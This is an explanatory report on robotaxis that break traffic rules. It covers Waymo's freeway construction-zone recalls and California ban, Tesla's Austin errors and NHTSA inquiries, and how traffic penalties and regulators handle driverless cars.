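# Robotaxi driving that would get a human driver penalised, and how the public and regulators judge it

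## What is a robotaxi, and how are human drivers penalised?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. The passenger orders it through a phone app, and software steers, brakes and signals for the whole trip. Paying customers now ride in robotaxis in parts of the United States, China and the Gulf.

Robotaxis have also made illegal turns, passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes and misjudged pedestrians. A person who did the same could be fined, lose their licence or stand trial. Yet the companies report far fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark, the crash rate that researchers estimate for human drivers on comparable roads. To weigh these driving errors against the reported crash rates, it helps to know how the cars work, who runs them and what traffic penalties are for.

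### Driver assistance and automated driving

People use "self-driving" to mean either driver assistance or automated driving. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains the driver. An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits, without human supervision. The usual scale for classifying these systems runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a Level 2 car might keep itself centred in its lane and hold its distance from the car ahead, with the human responsible throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the human has to take over when those conditions end. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means no human needs to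 take over as long as the car stays within its limits. A Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere, but nobody sells one.

A car's automation level largely determines who is driving, at least in the engineering sense. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls in the United States, sums up Levels 0 to 2 in its public guide as "You Drive, You Monitor" and Levels 4 and 5 as "System Drives, You Ride". Tesla offers both arrangements. A private owner using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still the driver, and an officer who sees the car run a red light will ticket that person. A Tesla robotaxi with an empty driver's seat carries only passengers.

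An ADS works only within its operating limits, which the industry calls its "operational design domain". These are the places, road types, speeds and weather in which its maker designed it to drive or a regulator permits it to drive. The limits can shrink suddenly. Waymo, the largest American operator, had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). In November 2026, after a ban in California, it took its cars off every US freeway.

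On the road, the software runs a loop many times a second. It takes in data from cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses (Tesla relies on cameras), and many operators add a detailed stored map. The software uses this data to identify vehicles, people, signals and lane markings, and to predict where each moving thing is likely to go over the next few seconds. It then compares possible paths for safety, compliance with traffic rules, comfort and progress, and follows the best one until the loop repeats. When no path is good enough, the car can request remote assistance from staff elsewhere, who answer the software's queries or suggest a path, usually without steering. California's rules distinguish this from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department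 of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. If neither the software nor the staff can find a way forward, the car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping.

### The companies and their fleets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo's cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a state record and about 51,000 a day, according to official data examined in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).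 Nearly half the miles carried no passenger. The industry counts these empty miles as "rider-only miles", its term for miles with no human driver or safety operator in the car.

Tesla's scale is harder to establish. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas on its register in mid-November 2026, against 1,321 Waymo cars. About half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Registration does not show that a car is carrying anyone, and a crowd-sourced count two weeks later found just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in the whole country, fewer than on the Texas register alone. Kothari gave that count in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* and noted that Tesla had not explained whether its 10 million miles included driving under human supervision. Waymo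 had passed 200 million miles by August. Weekly mileage is probably a better guide to current activity. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, calculated that Waymo was driving seven times as far as Tesla each week nationally, although Tesla had overtaken it in Austin for a single week.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a purpose-built shuttle without a steering wheel. In July 2026 it won the first US approval to charge for rides in such a vehicle, as Popa reported in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026). The approval covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Inland News Today reported in *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) that the company planned to start paid rides in Las Vegas the following month and already offered free rides in parts of San Francisco.

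The main Chinese service is Apollo Go, from the search company Baidu. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported that it had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and driven more than 390 million automated kilometres (roughly 240 million miles). Baidu did not disclose its fleet size. Service in these cities ranges from testing only to fully driverless, as the business site 虎嗅 pointed out in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), so the total distance does not measure rider-only miles. Commercial service in Wuhan, once the company's showpiece, was suspended after a number of cars stalled in late March 2026 and has only partly resumed.

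Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, no longer operates. In October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV), which grants and restricts permits for driverless cars, took away Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024.

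### What a human driver stands to lose

American states punish bad driving in steps that serve different purposes. The details vary by state, and the examples here are from California.

The mildest penalty is the parking fine, which deters people from blocking kerbs and hydrants. The ticket goes on the car and the registered owner is liable, so the fine depends very little on who was driving. A company that owns a robotaxi can pay it as any other owner would.

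Running a red light, turning where a sign forbids it and passing a school bus with its red lights flashing are all moving violations. An officer who sees one ordinarily stops the car, identifies the driver and writes that person a citation. The fine, and the higher insurance premium that often follows, should make the driver more careful. A human who makes an illegal U-turn on an empty street usually pays nothing, because no officer sees it. A robotaxi has no human driver to cite, even when an officer sees the violation. Since July 2026, California police have instead been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which reports the alleged violation to the car's manufacturer.

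States also keep a tally of violations to identify habitual offenders and take them off the road, because fines alone would let a rich or stubborn driver carry on indefinitely. The California DMV adds one point to a driver's record for most moving violations and two for more serious ones, such as drunk or reckless driving. A driver who gets four points in one year, six in two years or eight in three is presumed to be a negligent operator, and the DMV can then suspend their licence.

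Both steps assume that driving habits belong to one person who holds one licence, and there is no clear equivalent for a fleet. If all of Waymo's cars shared a licence, then at 51,000 rides a day in California they could reach four points very quickly even if violations were rare. If each car had its own, hardly any would ever reach four, and suspending those few would achieve nothing, because the fault would lie in software that the other cars also run. California does apply the points system to the people who test or remotely operate the cars. The California Assembly briefing lists a limit of one point for test drivers and zero negligent-operator points for remote operators.

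Civil liability for negligence can cost a driver far more than a ticket, though it is not strictly a penalty. An injured person who sues has to show that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. If the claim succeeds, the driver or, more often, an insurer pays damages, mainly to compensate the victim. Reasonable care means what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. British law has a similar standard, the careful and competent driver, which is based on how a good human driver would behave rather than an average one. Someone hurt by a robotaxi can try to hold the company to a standard of that sort, or argue that the car was a defective product, which requires different evidence, much of it held by the company.

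The most serious step is a criminal charge, such as reckless driving, drunk driving or vehicular manslaughter. Criminal charges deter dangerous driving, and a prison sentence keeps a dangerous driver off the road for a while, but they also publicly blame someone. Prosecutors usually have to prove something about the driver's state of mind or condition, such as intoxication for drunk driving or, for reckless driving in California, wilful or wanton disregard for safety. Software has no will in this sense and cannot go to prison. A prosecutor can charge a company, or a manager who knew of a danger and ignored it, but the case then depends on decisions made at the company, perhaps months before the crash.

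### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

In the United States, different bodies hold these powers. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, outlines the basic division. NHTSA regulates vehicles and their equipment, while states license human drivers, register cars, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability.

NHTSA sets safety standards and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, so the agency does not approve each model before sale. Many of the standards were written for a driver with a steering wheel and pedals, which is why Zoox needed an exemption. When something goes wrong on the road, NHTSA can open an investigation, which usually takes 4 to 18 months according to the Congressional Research Service. The investigation may lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and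 its remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update, which may not require taking the car to a garage. Much of the agency's information comes through its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers the more capable driver assistance systems as well as ADS.

States don't issue driving licences to robotaxis, and most that allow the cars rely on permits. Wisconsin DOT's *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an undated public guide, lists who licenses the automation as "undetermined currently". California requires more than most states. A company must log 50,000 miles with a human test driver before the DMV will let it test an ordinary-sized car without one, and a separate body, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether it may run a commercial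 passenger service. Cities have little say. San Francisco's transport authority had to write to the commission in January 2023 to ask it to stop Waymo's commercial expansion across the city. Texas and Florida impose fewer restrictions, and Kothari found most of Tesla's fleet there.

Police enforce the traffic code under state law. They can deal with a human driver in minutes, but they have no authority over software design and cannot order a recall.

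This arrangement made sense while the driver and the vehicle were separate, but in a robotaxi the driver is part of the vehicle. States test whether a person can drive, whereas an automated driving system's ability to drive counts as vehicle performance. In 2017, federal officials strongly encouraged states to leave the regulation of vehicle performance to the federal government, which has not since introduced a driving test for software. The Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that researchers, companies and regulators still had no standard method for evaluating the safety of driving automation from Level 2 to Level 4.

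A minor crash in California in October 2021 led both state and federal regulators to act. Small rounding errors caused the software in a Pony.ai test car to detect a false mismatch in the car's location. The ADS shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California DMV withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA opened an investigation that ended in a recall of three vehicles, and it accepted the corrected code as a sufficient remedy. A human driver who hit the same sign might have received only a citation and a point on their driving record.

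## Why do robotaxis make illegal or erratic moves on ordinary streets?

A robotaxi can break traffic law even on an empty street, for instance by turning from the wrong lane. Such moves seldom hurt anyone, so few appear in crash statistics. They are still useful evidence about the software, because no other driver contributed to the mistake.

Companies rarely publish the causes, but Zoox's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), gives more detail than most. On 26 August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped there for a time. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 cases of its cars crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction, none of which led to a collision. A software update in November fixed some of the errors, and another reached every car on 19 December. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including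 test cars with a human driver. The filing gives no mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 62 cases.

Zoox traced the crossings to several causes. Sometimes the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles. If it mistakes a queueing car for a parked one, for example, it may steer around a queue it should join. Sometimes the route changed unexpectedly near the junction. In other cases, the car crossed the line in a clumsy attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic. Other companies' robotaxis have also made errors by misreading the scene, changing plans or putting the wrong rule first, as well as by relying on outdated maps.

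### Old maps and confusing signs

Just after 11 a.m. on 19 June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix stopped a Waymo for driving the wrong way and found no one at the wheel, according to The Independent's *Nobody’s home*. The car had entered the oncoming lanes beside roadworks. Waymo said inconsistent construction signs had led the car into the wrong lane and that it could not get back for about 30 seconds, Police1 reported. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police* places the roadworks at 7th and Osborn Road and includes the company's claim that the officer had blocked the car, keeping it in the way of oncoming traffic. The car then pulled into the next car park. The episode lasted about a minute. Police issued no ticket and wrote "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER" in the dispatch record.

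Roadworks also confuse human drivers, and one with the same excuse might have got off with a warning. But they pose an extra problem for a car that relies on a stored map. The map usually helps by supplying each lane's direction before the cameras can see it, but a road crew can reverse a lane overnight. The software then has to weigh the cones and signs ahead against an outdated map, and if the signs contradict one another, it may wrongly follow the map. Waymo blamed the signs in Phoenix, so we can only guess whether the map contributed.

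In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter dated eight days before the Phoenix stop, NHTSA asked Waymo how it limited the effect of signs and barriers that someone had moved after the company mapped an area.

### Gates, chains and poles

The letter was part of an inquiry NHTSA opened on 13 May 2024 into Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, then fitted to about 444 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries. Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, driven in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby, and entered construction zones.

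Waymo had reported the collisions itself under the Standing General Order. NHTSA learned of the wrong-way driving and the incidents in construction zones from public reports. The order doesn't cover illegal moves that end without a crash, so NHTSA can easily miss them unless a passenger or bystander makes them public.

Officials wrote in the June letter that several of the collisions involved clearly visible objects that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A person can easily see a chain across an entrance, but software has more trouble because the chain is too thin to reflect many laser pulses and looks nothing like the cars and people that fill most training data. A gate may resemble the fence beside it. NHTSA also asked about the opposite error, in which a car responds to a sign or signal that is not there, and about normally stationary objects that are moving, such as something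 on a trailer.

When NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, it had 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The count probably rose from 22 more because officials had asked for every known case since July 2021 than because the driving got worse. Waymo issued two recalls during the inquiry. The first followed a May 2024 crash in which an empty car hit a utility pole. The second became public in May 2025 and covered 1,212 cars. Government Technology reported that it followed at least 16 low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA cited both recalls and its own analysis of the data when it closed the case, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

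The software update did not end such collisions. In July 2025, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped for the closed barrier arm of a car park, then moved forward at about 2 mph and touched it, according to a federal crash report republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Since the car stopped for the arm, the software had presumably detected it. If so, the fault lay in the later decision to move, and better detection would not have prevented the collision.

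### A hazard seen and driven into

Waymo's flooded-road recall also involved a car that detected a hazard but didn't stop for it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, but no one was injured, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

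The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo left the space for the cause blank. It limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which may reflect a conflict of priorities. A car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind, so software that strongly avoids stopping there may slow down and drive on through the water, which is reasonable only if the water is shallow. A human driver faces the same trade-off, but most people know that deep water can carry a car away and would accept the risk of being hit from behind.

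On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This did not change how the cars responded to water, and the company was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May. Such restrictions take effect quickly, but they only work where the company can predict flooding.

The following month, Waymo was more open about its software's priorities when it recalled software that could take cars into closed freeway lanes. One cause listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

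### Hesitation between two plans

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, and within days passengers had posted videos of driving errors. The best-known shows a car entering a junction in the left-turn lane with its indicator on. The steering wheel wobbled, and instead of turning left the car went straight into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Carrier Management (2025) reported that it stayed there for about six seconds, while CBS News reported ten. The lane was empty, according to The Star's *Tesla robotaxi incidents draw scrutiny from US safety agency* (2025), and a driver behind honked.

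The wobble looks like the software switching between plans. Suppose it scores each possible path, where lower is better, and gives the left turn 10.0 and the path straight ahead 10.2. The car starts to turn. A moment later, a shadow or a passing car adds 0.3 to the score for turning, and going straight becomes the better option. If the ranking keeps changing, the steering wheel moves back and forth while the car rolls forward, until it has gone too far to follow either path properly. Engineers can add a penalty for changing plans. A penalty of 1.0 would have kept this car in its turn, but too large a penalty would also hold a car to a plan that had become dangerous. This explanation fits the video but is unconfirmed, as Tesla's software relies heavily on neural networks and may not keep separate scores in this form.

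Other videos from Austin showed cars dropping passengers in the middle of multi-lane roads, driving over a kerb and speeding. One car braked so hard for no visible reason that the passenger's belongings landed on the floor. The fans Tesla had invited to the trial also posted hours of trouble-free driving, so their videos give little idea of how often the errors happened, but as fans they had no obvious motive to exaggerate them. NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information. The Star noted that such contacts often end without a formal investigation.

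### Tesla's driver assistance makes similar errors

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes errors like those of robotaxis, but it is driver assistance, so the human driver is responsible for its violations. NHTSA is examining these errors across a far larger fleet than the robotaxis. On 7 October 2025 it opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after identifying 58 incidents involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

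Most of the reports in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) concern red lights or opposing lanes. In six cases a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and crashed into other vehicles, and four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely, rather like the Waymo at the barrier arm. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. Other cars crossed double yellow lines, tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs, or went straight on from a turn-only lane, as the robotaxi in Austin did.

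When a human is in the driver's seat, NHTSA also has to consider whether that person had enough warning to intervene. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly at a red light has some reason to relax, and may be slow to react if it sets off again before the light changes. The incident count for these cars cannot fairly be compared with a robotaxi fleet's, because attentive drivers correct many errors before anything happens, and regulators never hear about most of those corrections.

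The inquiry has moved slowly. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but it got a five-week extension and then another to 9 March for the crash data (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA later moved the deadline for one answer again, to 17 April (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). The inquiry was still running in March, when NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into how the software handles poor visibility, according to Electrek. The agency does not appear to have upgraded or closed the traffic-violation inquiry since then.

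### Breaking rules on purpose

Companies may intend some of the illegal driving. In October 2026 NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) is thin, with three videos, four incidents and no crashes in a fleet that the agency estimated at 1,000 cars. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) calculates that the deadline for that decision falls around 21 January 2027.

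If the cars did speed, the software may have missed a sign or failed to register that the lower limit applied at that hour. Alternatively, Tesla may allow its cars some margin above the limit, as many human drivers allow themselves. That would be company policy rather than an error for engineers to fix. Videos taken from outside the cars cannot show which explanation is correct.

Waymo adopted a policy of more assertive driving in 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a Waymo at a four-way stop in San Francisco that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Seconds later it changed lanes without signalling. More assertive driving has advantages for customers. One regular passenger, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, had until recently avoided them for trips downtown because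 they were not agile enough. But outsiders can no longer easily tell whether a move is a bug or the result of a decision by Waymo. The illegal U-turn that police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make in September 2025 could have been either.

There is a reasonable case for giving robotaxis some flexibility, because following the rules rigidly can obstruct traffic. When a delivery van blocks a narrow street with a solid centre line, a robotaxi that will not cross the line holds up all the vehicles behind it. At a busy four-way stop where drivers edge forward to claim their turn, a robotaxi that waits until every other car is completely still could wait a long time.

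A large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gives some idea of how caution can affect a whole fleet. Waymo told the state's utilities commission that its cars made 1,593 stops in the affected area during the worst of the outage. The cars resolved more than 96% of these by themselves, leaving at most 63 that needed staff to retrieve the car. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the traffic lights going out.

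Even NHTSA seems to accept that a car may sometimes have to go where it normally should not. In the June 2024 letter, officials asked Waymo how it defined the conditions under which its cars could use opposing lanes, but did not tell the company to keep out of them altogether.

The objection is that a company should not choose which laws to break. A person who rolls through a stop sign decides for one car and risks a ticket, while a company that adjusts its software decides for thousands of cars and has a commercial interest in quicker trips. Many of the people who bear the added risk, such as pedestrians, are not its customers and have no say in its decision, whereas they can vote for the legislators who write the traffic code. If a rule obstructs traffic, the company can ask for an exemption, as Zoox did for its vehicles without steering wheels.

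Waymo's defenders could answer that no legislature will foresee every blocked lane and that police have always tolerated sensible departures from the law. This is persuasive for the delivery van, but it doesn't excuse changing lanes without a signal, which saves no time and gives other drivers no warning. A fair compromise would be for companies to declare their exceptions in advance and for a regulator to be able to refuse them. NHTSA took a step in that direction with its question to Waymo, but only after 22 incidents. The exceptions would also have to be precise enough for someone to check whether a car had kept to them.

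### Turning traffic law into conditions a computer can check

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most driving software learns from recorded driving, with no separate step for learning the law. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, the software may learn to do so too. Traffic laws also differ across borders. During a trial of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in China, the software repeatedly broke lane and signal rules, exposing owners to penalty points and possible licence suspension.

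The usual alternative is for experts to write each legal rule as a logical condition that a computer can test against the car's movements. For a rule that a driver must not overtake a vehicle signalling a left turn, the experts first separate the situation from the duty. The situation is that the car is on a road, there is a vehicle ahead of it, and that vehicle's left indicator is on. The words "must not" mark the duty as a prohibition.

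Next, the computer has to recognise when the rule applies. Jian and colleagues split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with tags from a catalogue of 227 road features and events. A provision applies when all its tags also describe the scene around the car. If the van ahead has no indicator on, one of the overtaking ban's tags is unmatched, so the computer doesn't apply the ban.

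The last step produces a condition that the computer can check continuously:

The car never overtakes a vehicle ahead of it while that vehicle is signalling left.

A programmer still has to define "overtaking" and "signalling" before software can follow this rule. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres a second, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 8. It closes the gap by 7 metres a second, so it will reach the van in just under three seconds. An indicator flashes once or twice a second, so the software may need two seconds to confirm that the van is signalling. By then the gap is down to 6 metres, and the robotaxi may already be partly across the centre line. If overtaking begins when the robotaxi leaves its lane, it has broken the rule. If overtaking begins when it draws level with the van, it still has time to brake. A human driver would use judgement, and a court would rarely need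 to decide the question, but the software needs a numerical threshold for when overtaking begins.

Perception errors cause errors in the legal check. A double-parked van often has its hazard lights on, and if another vehicle hides the right-hand lamp, the left one looks like an indicator. The computer would then prevent the robotaxi from passing the parked van.

Experts need a long time to write such conditions by hand for a whole traffic code, and they have to revise them whenever the law changes. Jian and colleagues tried to automate the work with a language model. Used on its own, the model found about 96% of the tags that belonged to each provision, but only 19% of the tags it proposed were right. It would link any mention of traffic lights to junctions and pedestrian crossings, even where the law mentioned neither. It made these errors even though it did well on questions from the Chinese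 driving-licence exam. After the researchers trained a short prompt for each tag, the model still found 95% of the correct tags, and 76% of its proposals were right. About one proposed tag in four was therefore still wrong, which is far too many for rules that a car must obey at speed.

The researchers then used their method to monitor real cars running 20 automated driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic to what their software detected, which made it safe to stage conflicts. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, pedestrians on marked crossings and oncoming traffic at junctions without signals. Seventeen of the 20 (85%) crossed lane markings illegally, for example by driving over double yellow lines or changing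 lanes across a solid white one. Experts checked and confirmed the violations.

Jian and colleagues suspect that much of this software represents other road users only as physical objects, with a position and a size but no legal status. Such a system would treat an ambulance like any other large van and pull out in front of it whenever the gap is wide enough. This would also explain the lane-marking violations, since paint does not physically stop a car. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from how the cars moved and did not examine the software.

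The failure rates are weak evidence of how often commercial robotaxis break the law, because the test used research systems and its organisers built the 15 scenarios to provoke violations. The scenarios drew on situations in which human drivers often commit violations, but no human drivers took the test.

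## Why have robotaxis driven into closed lanes, past police signals and into the way of emergency crews?

The Chinese competition tested research software in staged conflicts. In 2026, Waymo's commercial fleet made similar errors on American freeways while road crews were working. The company's recall filings record when many of these errors happened and give part of the reason.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

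On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more Waymos did the same on 19 April. The closures were planned, so in principle they could have been on the cars' maps. Waymo told NHTSA that its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six entries on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

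On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction. This time the cars were already on the freeway and drove between the cones marking off the closed lanes. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again until it could find the causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. None of the 13 entries led to a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

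In May, a Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée home from San Mateo to San Francisco drove through a freeway construction zone. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade describes seeing merging lanes, construction signs and police in the distance, and says the car "sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade had expected to die. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40. His account is consistent with Waymo's statement that the defect may cause cars to "enter and drive at speed" in construction zones, although a frightened passenger may misjudge speed.

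In California, a human who passed a ramp-closure sign or drove between the cones would normally get a citation and a point on their driving record, with a higher fine because of the work zone. Driving on with police behind could be charged as evading an officer, a misdemeanour that can bring up to a year in jail, or a felony if the driver shows wilful or wanton disregard for safety. The prosecutor would have to prove that the driver meant to get away, which someone lost among the cones could plausibly deny.

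### The cause Waymo gave, and its first fix

The recall, number 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, the only one then able to drive on freeways without a human. Waymo told NHTSA that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and may have done both at once.

As with the flooded road, the software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in a fast lane. If so, it could have treated a gap between two cones as a safe way out. This is a guess, because Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards".

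Waymo responded with a software update that improved how its cars recognised construction zones, ranked those zones higher against other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistance staff do more for a car that had entered a zone.

Waymo updated its cars quickly. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, described the remedy as still under development, but Waymo later said it had started installing the update on 16 June. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the last car received the software by 29 June.

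### The autumn entries and the California ban

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next set of recall documents, reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three Waymos drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

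The California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, using a power it gained in April to restrict the types of road a company can use. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. He added that these incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

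The order became public on 17 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, presumably outside California, since KQED reported that the order also covers testing. Potter adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable.

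On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them recurring. The counts favour the DMV, with 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, when every car had had the June software for months. Waymo could fairly reply that its fleet grew by about 16% between the two recalls and that its cars must have passed many closures correctly. Without the number of closures they passed, nobody can calculate whether the software had improved. Even a low failure rate would not fully answer the DMV, because each entry puts people on foot in front of a car that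 may be travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second). Crash comparisons offer little reassurance here because they leave out freeway miles.

### Why the first fix may not have held

The recall documents show that the June update addressed recognition and priorities, but cars with later software still entered closed lanes. The second recall also concerns recognition. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The explanations that follow are inferences.

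The new priorities may have done little good when recognition was poor. Suppose the software gives entering a closed lane a penalty of 50, multiplied by its estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, and gives braking hard in fast traffic a penalty of 30. The car will then brake only if the estimate is above 60%. Doubling the closed-lane penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 30%, which prevents many entries. But if the cones are far apart and half hidden by traffic, the estimate may be only 20%, and the car will still drive in. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would lower the threshold to 3%, and then a single stray cone might make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. Waymo's real software is certainly more complicated, but any system that weighs these two dangers faces the same difficulty.

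In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at the entrance to planned work zones. Better information about planned work is a sensible response, but it helps less when a crew starts early, extends a closure or moves the cones overnight. A month later, after Waymo had responded to the Phoenix entries, its Bay Area cars entered closed lanes by a different route. The company may have fixed each pattern it had seen without fixing the cars' general ability to tell which lanes are open.

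The June recall did not cover the sixth-generation cars, because they could not yet drive on freeways without a human. They have different sensors from the fifth-generation cars, so a fix tuned on the older cars might have worked less well on them. This could explain only some of the autumn entries into closed lanes, because fifth-generation cars kept entering them too.

It would also have been hard to test the fix in the time Waymo took. If the old software failed at one closure in 10,000, the cars would need to handle about 30,000 closures in a row without entering one for the company to be 95% confident that the new version was better. They could not have encountered that many on freeways in nine days, particularly while Waymo was restricting freeway driving. Engineers can simulate that many closures, but only of the kinds they think to include.

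The entries were also clustered, with at least 15 of the 24 happening on just three days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November). Most likely, several cars met the same closure and, running the same software, made the same mistake. Human drivers vary more, so one may drive into a confusing set of cones while the next hundred go round. A fleet operator could make up for this by warning all its other cars within seconds of the first mistake. Waymo either had no such warning on those days or could not issue it fast enough.

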